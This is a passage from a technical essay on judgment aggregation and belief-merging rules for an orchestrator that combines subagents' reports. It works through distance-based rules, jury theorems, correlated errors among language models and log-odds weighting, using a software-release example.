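Several of these are useful to an orchestrator. If one subagent runs only the tests and reports (1,?,?), while another runs only the scan and reports (?,1,?), IC2 combines the two reports into (1,1,1) without voting. IC5 and IC6 let two teams merge their reports separately. If one team's result is a tie between A's and B's answers and the other's is a tie between B's and C's, B's answer is the result for everyone. IC7 and IC8 cover facts that arrive late. If the release case has ended in its three-way tie and the orchestrator then learns for certain that the tests pass, it can strike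 out C's answer and keep the other two without going back to the reports.

Claim-by-claim majority fails IC0. Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem does not rule out a rule that satisfies all nine postulates, because none of the nine requires independence. Distance-based rules violate independence, as Duddy and Piggins point out in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*. These rules may also return several answers, whereas the theorem covers only rules that return a single complete report.

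Konieczny and Pino Pérez also proved that a rule satisfies IC0 to IC8 exactly when it uses only the reports to rank all conceivable answers, permitted or not, and then returns the highest-ranked answers that satisfy the constraint. The ranking may contain ties and must meet six conditions that mirror the postulates. Distances are a convenient way to produce such a ranking. The sum rule satisfies all nine postulates with any distance that is symmetric and zero only between identical answers.

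### Following the majority or sparing the outlier

The nine postulates leave open how much a large group may override a small one. Two further postulates answer this in different ways.

Under the *majority postulate*, a group's answer prevails if its reports are repeated often enough in the profile, though the number of repetitions needed can depend on the case. The sum rule satisfies this postulate because enough copies of a report will outweigh any others. This property is useful to an orchestrator but also risky, because the orchestrator can easily produce copies by running the same model again.

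The *arbitration postulate* favours answers in the middle. Suppose one subagent reports that two servers are both up, and another reports that both are down. "Only the first is up" is closer to each report than the other report is. If a merging rule ranks "both up" and "both down" equally, the postulate requires it to rank this middle answer above them. The sum rule violates the postulate because all four possible answers have a total distance of 2, so they tie.

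Rules that satisfy the arbitration postulate are meant to keep every source's distance from the answer small, whereas majority rules keep the total distance small. The difference appears once a third subagent also reports that both servers are up.

| Answer | Distances to the three reports | Sum | Largest | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | 0, 0, 2 | **2** | 2 | 4 |
| Only the first up | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | **1** | **3** |
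| Only the second up | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | **1** | **3** |
| Both down | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The sum rule gives the result that both servers are up. The *max rule*, which minimises the largest distance, gives the result that exactly one is up, although no subagent reported that. The result would be the same if a hundred subagents reported both servers up and one reported both down, because the largest distance doesn't depend on how many subagents gave each report. Adding the squares of the distances favours compromise less strongly. It gives the same result as the max rule here, a tie between the compromise and the majority's report at three against one, and the majority's report from four against one.

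The max rule also violates IC6, one of the nine postulates. In the earlier example, two subagents contradict each other completely, and the max rule gives the result that exactly one server is up. If a third subagent then reports only that the first server is up, the obvious conclusion is that the first is up and the second down, and IC6 requires it. But under the max rule, this outcome is still tied with "only the second up". That outcome was already at distance 1 from both original reports, so being at distance 1 from the new one doesn't raise its largest distance.

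The *leximax rule* fixes this. It sorts each answer's distances from largest to smallest, compares the largest, and breaks ties with the next largest. Here it compares 1, 1, 0 with 1, 1, 1 and picks "only the first up". Leximax satisfies all nine postulates and the arbitration postulate, but it still picks a compromise over the answer given by a hundred matching reports, because it compares the largest distances first.

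### Compromises suit goals better than facts

Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the two kinds of rule with four co-owners of a block of flats, who are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. The constraint is that building two or more will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind about the rent. The third wants nothing built and no rent increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park but no rent increase, which the constraint makes impossible.

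The sum rule selects the outcome in which everything is built and the rent goes up. The total distance is only 5, but the owner who wanted nothing accounts for 4 of it. Leximax selects an outcome with either the tennis court or the car park and no change in rent. The total distance rises to 6, but no owner is further than 2 from the outcome. Many people would find that fairer, even though no owner proposed it.

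Whether servers are running is a question of fact. The answer "exactly one is up" treats the subagents evenly, but the servers' actual state does not depend on which subagents the answer satisfies. Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguish between merging to represent what the reports contain and merging to identify the true state of the world. Only the first makes sense for goals, since goals are not true or false. An orchestrator that is establishing facts needs the second.

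*Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis) treats each report as a noisy signal of the true state and considers a rule good if it picks the state that makes the reports most likely. If each of the three subagents independently has a 10% chance of being wrong about each server, an error is nine times less likely than a correct claim. The reports contain two errors if both servers are up and three if only the first is up, so they are nine times more likely in the first case. When the claims are logically independent and the error rates are equal and below one half, the sum rule always picks the state that requires the fewest errors, which is also the state that makes the reports most likely. The compromise rules have no such justification.

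The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case where a compromise looks more plausible. One financial expert predicts that four shares will all rise, and another predicts that all four will fall. An arbitration rule gives the result that exactly two will rise, without settling which. Both experts may well be partly right, but if each errs independently from share to share, their predictions don't support two rises over four, because the two predictions contain exactly four errors in total whatever happens. The sum rule returns a tie between all sixteen possible outcomes, which fairly reflects what the experts have established.

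In some cases the orchestrator should rule out mixtures. If two doctors propose different treatments, combining half of each may be useless or dangerous. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe rules with a *disjunction property*, which requires the result to come from the submitted reports if any of them is compatible with the constraint. The *leximin rule*, which sorts the distances from smallest to largest and prefers the answer with the smallest first entry, has this property and satisfies all nine postulates. The property is easier to justify for beliefs than for goals, but it assumes that somebody is completely right. In the release case it would exclude (0,0,0), where both checks fail, even though B and C could each have missed the problem that the other found.

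### Counting whole reports

The *drastic distance* is 0 if two answers are identical and 1 otherwise. If the orchestrator adds up drastic distances, an answer's total is the number of reports that differ from it. The rule then picks the most common whole report among those that satisfy the constraint. For the servers, it picks "both up". In the release case, the three reports tie again, with a total of 2 each.

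If reports can be incomplete, the rule picks the permitted answer that is compatible with the most reports. This is approval voting, in which each voter may support any number of candidates. Konieczny and Pino Pérez cite a theorem that favours this method when each source gives a set of possibilities and the sources are reliable enough. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, showed that merging the beliefs of reliable agents identifies the true state in the limit as the number of agents grows, but an orchestrator with five subagents is far from that limit.

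The drastic distance ignores partial agreement. Suppose seven subagents each judge 20 unconnected claims. Five examine the right version of the software, and each makes one mistake, on a different claim. The other two examine the wrong version and return identical reports that are wrong about every claim. The drastic distance selects those two reports because they are the only ones that match. With Hamming distance, the sum rule gets all 20 claims right, because at least four of the seven subagents are right about each claim.

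On long agendas, hardly any two reports will match exactly, so the drastic distance, which only checks whether whole reports match, gives the orchestrator little information. However, it does offer protection against lying. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011) examines when a source can gain by misreporting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of the results, the drastic distance generally resists such manipulation, while Hamming distance generally does not.

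### Do linked claims count twice?

Duddy and Piggins object that Hamming distance counts the same disagreement more than once when claims are linked. A and B both report that the tests pass but disagree about the scan, so the constraint forces them to disagree about the release too. Their Hamming distance is 2, though they disagree about only one check. B and C disagree about both checks, but their distance is also 2 because they agree that the release is unsafe. According to *Measuring Dissimilarity between Judgment Sets*, simply counting disagreements is adequate only when the claims are logically independent.

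Duddy and Piggins propose measuring the distance between two reports as the smallest number of coherent changes that turn one into the other. Two permitted reports are one change apart if no other permitted report keeps everything on which they agree. A is then one change from B and one from C, while B and C are two changes apart. The totals in the release case become 2 for (1,1,1), 3 for (1,0,0), 3 for (0,1,0) and 4 for (0,0,0). The tie is broken because (1,1,1) alone has the smallest total, so the software ships.

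Here the correction has the same effect as leaving *r* out of the count and voting on the two checks. This is reasonable because each subagent worked out *r* from its findings on *p* and *q*, so its vote on *r* adds no evidence. If each finding is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others, and each check was equally likely to pass or fail beforehand, then a check with two votes for passing and one against is 90% likely to pass, and the release is 81% likely to be safe.

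But the correction also brings back a problem that the sum rule had avoided. When three subagents each find a different one of three checks failing, the answer that every check passes is one step from each report, for a total of 3, while each submitted report has a total of 4. The orchestrator would therefore release software that all three subagents report as unsafe. On the same assumptions as before, the probability that the software is safe is about 73%, so "safe" is the better guess, but shipping on that basis would still be reckless if a vulnerability does far more harm than a delay.

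So the objection is sound if the aim is to guess the facts and the subagents' errors are independent. But if several subagents reached "unsafe" by different routes because the software has a fault that none of them has located precisely, their agreement on *r* is evidence. The stakes may also justify giving the safety verdict extra influence, but it would be better to do this by setting a higher threshold for releasing software than by letting that influence depend on how many linked claims happen to be on the orchestrator's agenda.

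### The result depends on the list of claims

Everaere and colleagues give an example in which a redundant question changes the outcome. Suppose four subagents check which of two servers are down. One reports that neither is, another that only the first is, another that only the second is, and the last that both are. The orchestrator puts three claims on its agenda:

- Neither server is down.
- Only the first server is down.
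- Only the second server is down.

Each claim gets one vote out of four, so the majority rejects all three. This result is consistent and implies that both servers are down. The sum rule returns the same answer, with a total distance of 3 against 5 for each alternative. Yet three of the four subagents reject that conclusion, and each of the four possibilities has the support of exactly one subagent. If the orchestrator adds the claim "both servers are down", whose truth value already follows from the other three, all four possibilities tie at a total distance of 6.

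Everaere and colleagues contrast two procedures. In *project-then-aggregate*, each source first answers the questions on the agenda, and the orchestrator combines the answers. In *merge-then-project*, the orchestrator first merges all the sources' beliefs, then derives the answers it needs from the result. With one claim for each server, merging first gives every possibility a total distance of 4, so the orchestrator neither accepts nor rejects any of the listed claims, and adding a redundant question doesn't change this.

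The two orders can produce answers that contradict each other. Everaere and colleagues report that this can happen with all the usual distances, even if the aggregation rule follows the majority whenever the majority is consistent. The two orders give the same result for suitably matched rules if the agenda lists every possible state of the world. This is practical for two servers, but 20 yes-or-no facts have more than a million possible states.

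The release case also depends on the agenda. Hamming distance gives a three-way tie when *r* is on the list, but without *r* the sum rule accepts *p* and *q*, from which *r* follows. An orchestrator that makes up its questions as it goes could therefore reach different decisions from the same findings on different runs. It can reduce the problem by giving each basic fact one claim and settling the list before the reports come in. Merging first avoids the problem more thoroughly, but it requires subagents to pass on what they know in a form the orchestrator can merge, which most of them don't do now.

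### What a tie means

A tie can arise because the sources have no information or because they contradict each other. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann (2003), in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, argue that a merged result should distinguish these cases. If everyone in a group is indifferent between two films and a passer-by recommends one, the group may as well follow the recommendation. The recommendation is a weaker reason to choose that film if the group is already divided.

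By IC2, a lowest total distance of 0 means that the reports are compatible with one another and with the constraint, and anything higher means that they conflict. If three subagents had each reported (?,?,?), all four permitted answers would tie at 0, whereas in the release case three answers tie at 4. An orchestrator that passes on its merged answer should therefore pass on the total too.

The tied answers in the release case all have Hamming distances of 0, 2 and 2, so no way of combining the distances can break the tie without favouring a particular subagent. Changing what the rule measures does break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a method by Miller and Osherson that changes the reports instead of the outcome, using the smallest set of changes that makes the claim-by-claim majority consistent while keeping each report consistent. In the release case, one change is enough. If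 B had also reported failing tests, the majority would be (0,1,0), and if C had also reported a vulnerability, it would be (1,0,0). Both answers block the release.

| Rule | Merged answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Hamming distances | (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | Open |
| Leximax with Hamming distance | (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | Open |
| Sum of drastic distances | (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | Open |
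| Sum of coherent steps (Duddy and Piggins) | (1,1,1) | Release |
| Fewest changes to the reports (Miller and Osherson) | (1,0,0), (0,1,0) | Do not release |

All five rules return only consistent answers, but between them they support every possible decision. A designer who picks a rule because it avoids ties therefore decides the release case without examining the software. Rerunning the scan or the tests would give the orchestrator more information, as the example with the fourth source showed.

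### Computing cost

Listing every possible answer is easy for three claims, which have eight combinations, but fifty claims have about 10¹⁵. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that finding the closest permitted answer is computationally hard in general, citing work by Ulle Endriss and colleagues, who proved the problem complete for a class of problems that includes all of NP. An algorithm that always solved merging quickly could therefore be used to solve every other problem in that class quickly, and nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists.

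These completeness results compare problems with one another, so they don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The completeness results still hold, but any lower bound on the running time of merging that assumed the hypothesis is no longer supported.

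A problem that is hard in general can still be quick to solve in some cases. Slavkovik points out that many logical reasoning problems require a lot of computation, but that researchers have found optimisation methods for them. The sum rule looks for the permitted answer that contradicts the fewest votes, so existing solvers for maximum satisfiability, which search for the assignment that violates the fewest conditions, can handle it directly. Most orchestrators have short agendas and will not need these solvers.

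The *average-voter rule*, which the encyclopedia credits to Grandi, is a substitute that needs less computation. The orchestrator picks the submitted report with the smallest total distance to the others. With *n* reports, this takes at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, however many combinations of answers there are. If every submitted report satisfies the constraint, the result does too, and its total distance is never more than twice the lowest possible. This bound holds because at least one report is no further than average from the best answer, and going from that report to the others by way of the best answer at most doubles the total.

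In the example with seven subagents and 20 claims, the average-voter rule picks one of the five reports from the right version of the software and gets 19 claims right, while the full sum rule gets all 20. In the release case, the average-voter rule ends in the same three-way tie.

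## When is agreement among AI agents evidence that they are right?

A merged answer can satisfy every constraint and still be false. Agreement among agents makes an answer more likely to be true only if the agents are accurate enough and don't all tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a single yes-or-no question. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *c* of being right, that *c* is above one half, and that voters err independently, so learning that one voter is wrong does not change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows.

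If three agents are each independently right with probability *c* = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With eleven agents, that probability rises to about 0.92. When *c* is below one half, adding agents makes the majority less likely to be right. If *c* = 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability 0.35 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.25.

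These figures are averages over all possible splits of the vote, and a particular split can be much weaker evidence. Suppose "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. At *c* = 0.7, each independent vote for "yes" multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3, and each vote for "no" divides them by 7/3. Three votes to none makes "yes" 93% likely. A split of two to one or six to five leaves it at 70%, the same as a single agent's vote. If the three agents are copies that always answer alike, their unanimous "yes" is also only 70% likely to be right.

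### Many linked claims

Dietrich and List prove a version of the theorem for any number of linked claims, including numerical ones. Their Theorem 4 covers the median rule, which takes the median report on each claim. For yes-or-no claims, this is majority voting. The theorem assumes that the agents are independent, equally reliable, and competent on every claim. An agent is competent on a number if, whatever the true situation, it has more than a 50% chance of not overestimating the number and more than a 50% chance of not underestimating it. Under these assumptions, the median becomes more accurate on every claim as the group grows, and the probability that it is exactly right approaches 1.

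An agent can be competent in this sense and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose several agents count the bugs in a module, and each count is exactly right 30% of the time, too low 35% and too high 35%. The median of three counts is right 44% of the time, and the median of eleven 70%.

The truth respects the constraint, so the probability that the merged answer contradicts itself also approaches zero. List's result that the paradox can become practically certain in large groups is consistent with this. In his case the agents are competent on *p* and *q* but not on *r*, so Theorem 4 does not apply.

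Dietrich and List call the theorem's assumptions very unrealistic. Unequal reliability matters little, because a large group still finds the truth if its members are competent on average. Dependence between agents is a more serious problem, and it can arise when they communicate, read the same evidence or work under the same conditions. Misleading evidence can also make each agent more likely to be wrong than right.

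To deal with this, Dietrich and List define the situation to include every common cause of the agents' judgments. With those causes held fixed, the remaining errors can plausibly be independent, but the agents' accuracy varies from one situation to another. Theorem 5 requires only that the agents tend to be competent, meaning that an accuracy of 80% is at least as probable as an accuracy of 20%, and likewise for every other pair equally far above and below 50%. Larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy has a ceiling below 100% unless the agents are competent in every situation.

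Suppose all the agents rely on the same documentation, which is correct for 80% of software versions and outdated for the rest. Each agent is right with probability 0.8 if the documentation is correct and 0.2 if it is outdated. One agent is then right 68% of the time, a majority of three 74% and a majority of eleven 79%. Adding more agents cannot raise this above 80%, because most of them are wrong when the documentation is outdated.

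### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the error rates of the premise-based procedure (votes on *p* and *q*) and the conclusion-based procedure (a vote on *r* alone). In their model the agents are independent and equally accurate, and an agent's errors on the two checks are independent too. With *c* = 0.7, the model gives these probabilities of a correct verdict on *r*:

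| Truth | Agents | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks pass | 3 | 61% | 49% |
| Both checks pass | 11 | 85% | 47% |
| Exactly one check fails | 3 | 83% | 89% |
| Exactly one check fails | 11 | 93% | 99% |

When both checks pass, a majority of three accepts each check with probability 0.784, so the premise-based procedure accepts both with probability 0.784², or 0.61. Under the conclusion-based procedure, each agent votes for *r* with probability only 0.49, which is below one half, so adding agents makes the procedure less likely to accept a safe release. When a check fails, being less likely to accept *r* is an advantage.

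The premise-based procedure therefore approves more of the safe releases, but also more of the unsafe ones. Alabert and Farré prove that it is the better procedure if wrongly accepting *r* is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. With three agents, the conclusion-based procedure becomes better once a wrong release is more than *c*/(1 − *c*) times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is 2.3 times at *c* = 0.7 and 9 times at *c* = 0.9.

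The case for voting on the premises is stronger with larger panels. With eleven agents and *c* = 0.75, voting on the premises is best until a wrong release is about seven times as bad as a wrong refusal, and voting on the conclusion is best only once it is about 55 times as bad. Between those points, a third rule is best, under which the panel accepts *r* if the agents who accept both checks outnumber those who reject *p* and also outnumber those who reject *q*.

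This comparison gives equal weight to safe releases and to releases with exactly one failed check. If all four combinations of results on the two checks are equally likely instead, then with three agents at *c* = 0.7 the premise-based procedure is right 80.7% of the time and the other 80.9%. They disagree only when the three reports match those of A, B and C. The release is then safe with probability *c*², or 49%, so each procedure is right about half the time in these cases.

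A correct verdict can also rest on wrong findings. Suppose the tests pass but the software has a known vulnerability. An agent with *c* = 0.7 correctly rejects the release 79% of the time, but it reports both checks correctly only 49% of the time. The remaining 30% of the time, it rejects the release but leaves engineers looking for a test failure that doesn't exist. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) compared several procedures and found that, under some reasonable conditions, a premise-based procedure tracks the truth better than any other. They add that it is not always easy to implement.

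### Do distance-based rules find the truth?

In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger compare distance-based rules with a Bayesian analysis, which calculates how probable each answer is given the reports. They consider the Bayesian analysis optimal in theory, but find distance-based rules easier to apply because those rules presuppose less. A Bayesian orchestrator needs information about how accurate its agents are and how likely each answer was before they reported.

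With three agents in the release case, the sum rule agrees with the two voting procedures whenever they agree with each other, and ties when they don't. It therefore makes no error that both procedures would avoid, but it leaves the hardest profile undecided. Its accuracy follows from the figures above. At *c* = 0.7, if both checks pass, it is right about the release 48.5% of the time, wrong 38.5% and tied 13%. If exactly one check fails, the figures are 83%, 11% and 6%.

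In *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, Everaere and colleagues show that only some of the rules that satisfy the nine postulates for merging find the truth as the number of agents grows. Their theorem about large groups of reliable agents covers incomplete reports, so reliability has to mean more than not excluding the truth. An agent that always answers "no opinion" never excludes the truth, but it is useless. The theorem therefore assumes that each report is more likely to allow the true state of the world than to allow any particular false one. It also assumes that the agents are independent and equally reliable. In most of their simulations with the drastic distance, fairly small groups were enough to find the truth.

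### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of *N* agents that are right:

Var = *c*(1 − *c*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, the variance shrinks to zero as *N* grows, so the share settles at *c* and a majority is almost certain to be right if *c* is above one half. With a positive ρ, the variance approaches *c*(1 − *c*)ρ and shrinks no further. The same variance would result from a smaller number of independent agents, the *effective number of votes*:

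*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

For example, 15 agents with ρ = 0.4 count as 15/6.6, or about 2.3, independent votes. The effective number of votes never exceeds 1/ρ, however many agents vote.

| Agents | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| 15 | 6.25 | 2.27 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as more agents vote, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a situation in which each agent is right less than half the time. In the documentation example, that probability is 20% and ρ is about 0.26. Suppose instead that the agents are always right on half of the versions and right 60% of the time on the other half. ρ is then 0.25, nearly the same, but the majority of a large enough group is almost always right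 because each agent is right more than half the time in every situation. An orchestrator therefore needs to determine whether its agents share errors that can win a vote, which it can't do from ρ alone.

Errors can also be more correlated in bad cases than in good ones, and then a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one. Suppose five reviewers each approve a sound program with probability 0.8, independently. On faulty programs they always vote alike, and they approve 25% of them because they all overlook the same kind of bug. Unanimous approval then occurs for 33% of sound programs and 25% of faulty ones, so it is only weak evidence that a program is sound. Approval by exactly four of the five occurs only for sound programs. The example is extreme, but Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*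 that milder differences in correlation can have the same effect.

### Why scattered errors do less harm

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority under the *plurality rule*, which picks the most common answer. Everaere and colleagues cite a theorem by List and Robert Goodin that a large group of independent agents will find the truth by plurality if each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong answer.

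Suppose agents have to name the one faulty module out of eleven. Each agent is right 40% of the time and names each of the other ten modules 6% of the time. Most agents are wrong, but out of a hundred, about forty name the faulty module and about six name each of the others, so a plurality vote picks the right one. If one working module looked so suspicious that 45% of the agents named it, a plurality vote would pick that module instead, and adding agents would make this error more certain.

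In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) apply the same reasoning to repeated answers from one model. As more answers are added, the plurality vote on each question converges to the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is right. They tested 13 open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters in teams of up to 30 agents. On school mathematics problems, a single agent was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54% of the problems. But increasing the number of voting agents from two to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points on those problems, and by no more than 1.3 points on any of the four other benchmarks.

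The prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, which probably made the models' answers more uniform. Two models reasoned first despite this, and their errors were less correlated (ρ = 0.66, against 0.81 for the rest). Teams of 30 agents using these two models scored 7.2 and 2.8 points higher than a single agent. Making a model's output more random is not a substitute. When Fortuna and Bertalanič did this with one model, the team's answers included the right one more often, but plurality voting did no better because the extra answers were spread over wrong options.

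Mixing models helps most with numerical estimates, where one model's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. When five models from different developers roughly estimated unknown quantities, their combined estimates were off by 1.45 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 1.80 for the best single model. But models often err in the same direction. In a test of 15 small models on similar problems, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models, so 30 estimates gave only as much information as about 1.65 independent ones. On any given question, repeated estimates from one model were practically independent. The correlation came from the questions, which pushed each model towards a particular wrong value, much as the outdated documentation did.

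### Which models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This measure avoids counting two models as similar merely because both are usually right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
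| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement must come from some wrong options being more plausible than others, rather than from anything the models have in common. Agreement from either source is equally misleading to an orchestrator that counts votes.

Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. A shared base architecture added 8 points on HuggingFace, the only leaderboard with that information. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on errors more often, by about 13.5 points on Helm and 5 on HuggingFace. The models an orchestrator would most like to combine are therefore especially likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

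*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905, and three other models also beat the vote.

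The average model answered about 75% of the questions correctly. If models of that accuracy had erred independently, a majority vote of 15 would have been right on about 98%. Shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 points from that level, but the vote was still about ten points more accurate than the average model. The best single model was more accurate than the vote, so voting would have helped an orchestrator only if it had no way to identify that model.

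At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answer but voting fails to recover it. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

Some shared errors come from the test itself. A few of the hardest legal questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had an answer option that gave two different percentages. An orchestrator can supply a missing document, but polling more models without it would help little. Wrong answer keys also inflate the measured correlation between different models' errors, because the models that are actually right all appear to make the same mistake. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed estimation problems with implausible reference answers, the correlation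 fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks closer to the release case, such as deciding whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. The correlation was about 0.6 between open-weight models of different families and typically close to 1 between repeated answers from one model. Taking the majority of three repeated answers barely reduced the losses from wrong decisions. These correlations are between underlying scores, which are observed only as "approve" or "reject" votes. They are higher than correlations calculated from whether each answer was right or wrong, so they should not be used in the formula for effective votes.

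Li and Hai's model instead gives the error rate of an unlimited panel as Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*c*)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the panel is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent. Eleven independent agents would be wrong only about 1% of the time. In this model any positive correlation leaves some error, because some cases are always hard enough to mislead most of the panel. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the same limit for the best possible way of combining the votes, so changing the voting rule would not remove the remaining error.

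Studies disagree about how much it helps to use models from different families. Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on medical questions and found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models in different families. A panel of five models, which they selected for the information each added to the others, was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models. The best single model was wrong about 17% of the time, so the better panel improved on it by less than a percentage point.

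The fact that two models come from different developers is weak evidence that they err independently. After adjusting for capability and task, Li and Hai could not tell whether belonging to the same family made models more likely to err together on bad cases. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* also found no clear family effect. Manrique and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 gave answers more like Gemini's than like those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they measured agreement on all answers, which rises when both models are accurate. Testing the models together on questions with known answers is more informative, and the results can also guide a correction, such as giving each family a single vote, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses.

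Giving each copy of a model different instructions is cheaper than using several models, but it may not produce independent errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes an attempt at this in a mathematics competition, with some voting copies told to start from small cases and others to work backwards. The attempt failed, and the model's accuracy mattered far more than how the votes were organised. So if subagents A, B and C run on one model, labels such as "security reviewer" and "test reviewer" don't guarantee three independent opinions.

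None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and their results are mixed. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, which suggests that agreement between newer models may be weaker evidence than their accuracy implies. But in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, the two reasoning models repeated their own errors less consistently than the other models and gained the most from voting.

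## How much weight should each agent's report get?

A majority vote gives careful and careless agents equal weight, and it gives five copies of one model five votes. An orchestrator can correct for both by weighting the reports. If the agents err independently and the orchestrator knows how accurate each one is, a simple formula gives the best weights. Usually it has to estimate the accuracies, and the standard way of doing this without known answers can fail badly when several agents run on the same model.

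### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. As with equally accurate agents, each independent vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *c*/(1 − *c*), but *c* can now differ from one agent to the next. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each agent in effect casts a vote with weight

*w* = log(*c*/(1 − *c*))

and the answer with the larger total weight is the more probable one. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) calls this the log-odds rule. No other rule is right more often if the accuracies are correct and the errors independent.

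With natural logarithms, an agent with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and an agent with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. Five agents at 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.03, so the accurate agent outweighs them even if they all disagree with it. Its answer is then only 54% likely to be right, and if a sixth such agent also disagreed, its answer would more likely be wrong. An agent at 0.5 has zero weight. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, because a "yes" from an agent that is usually wrong is evidence for "no".

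*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to questions with *K* possible answers, where the weight becomes log((*K* − 1)*c*/(1 − *c*)). They shuffle the order of the options so that an agent's errors fall equally often on each wrong label. An agent that is right 40% of the time has a negative weight on yes-or-no questions but a weight of 0.69 on questions with four options, where guessing would succeed only 25% of the time. The paper also proves that the weighted vote is more accurate than the best single agent unless that agent's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. In the example above, the best agent's weight is that large, so the five weaker agents can never change the answer.

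Some agents miss real faults more often than they raise false alarms. Their "fault" votes then need a different weight from their "no fault" votes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) derives both weights in the same way.

### Weights in distance-based merging

To use weights in the sum rule, the orchestrator multiplies each report's distance by the weight of its source. It then looks for the permitted answer ω that minimizes

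*w*₁*d*(ω, γ₁) + … + *w*ₙ*d*(ω, γₙ)

A weight of 2 has the same effect as listing a report twice. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) lists the sum rule, which it calls the "median rule", among the rules that depend only on how many reports accept each claim. The weighted version uses the total weight of those reports instead. If each source's errors on different claims are independent, log-odds weights make the rule pick the permitted answer under which the reports are most likely.

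In the release case, suppose B is right about each check 90% of the time, and A and C are each right 70% of the time. B then gets a weight of 2.20, and A and C get 0.85 each.

| Answer | Distances to A, B, C | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 0, 2, 2 | 4 | 6.1 |
| (1,0,0) | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | **3.4** |
| (0,1,0) | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 6.1 |
| (0,0,0) | 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 5.6 |

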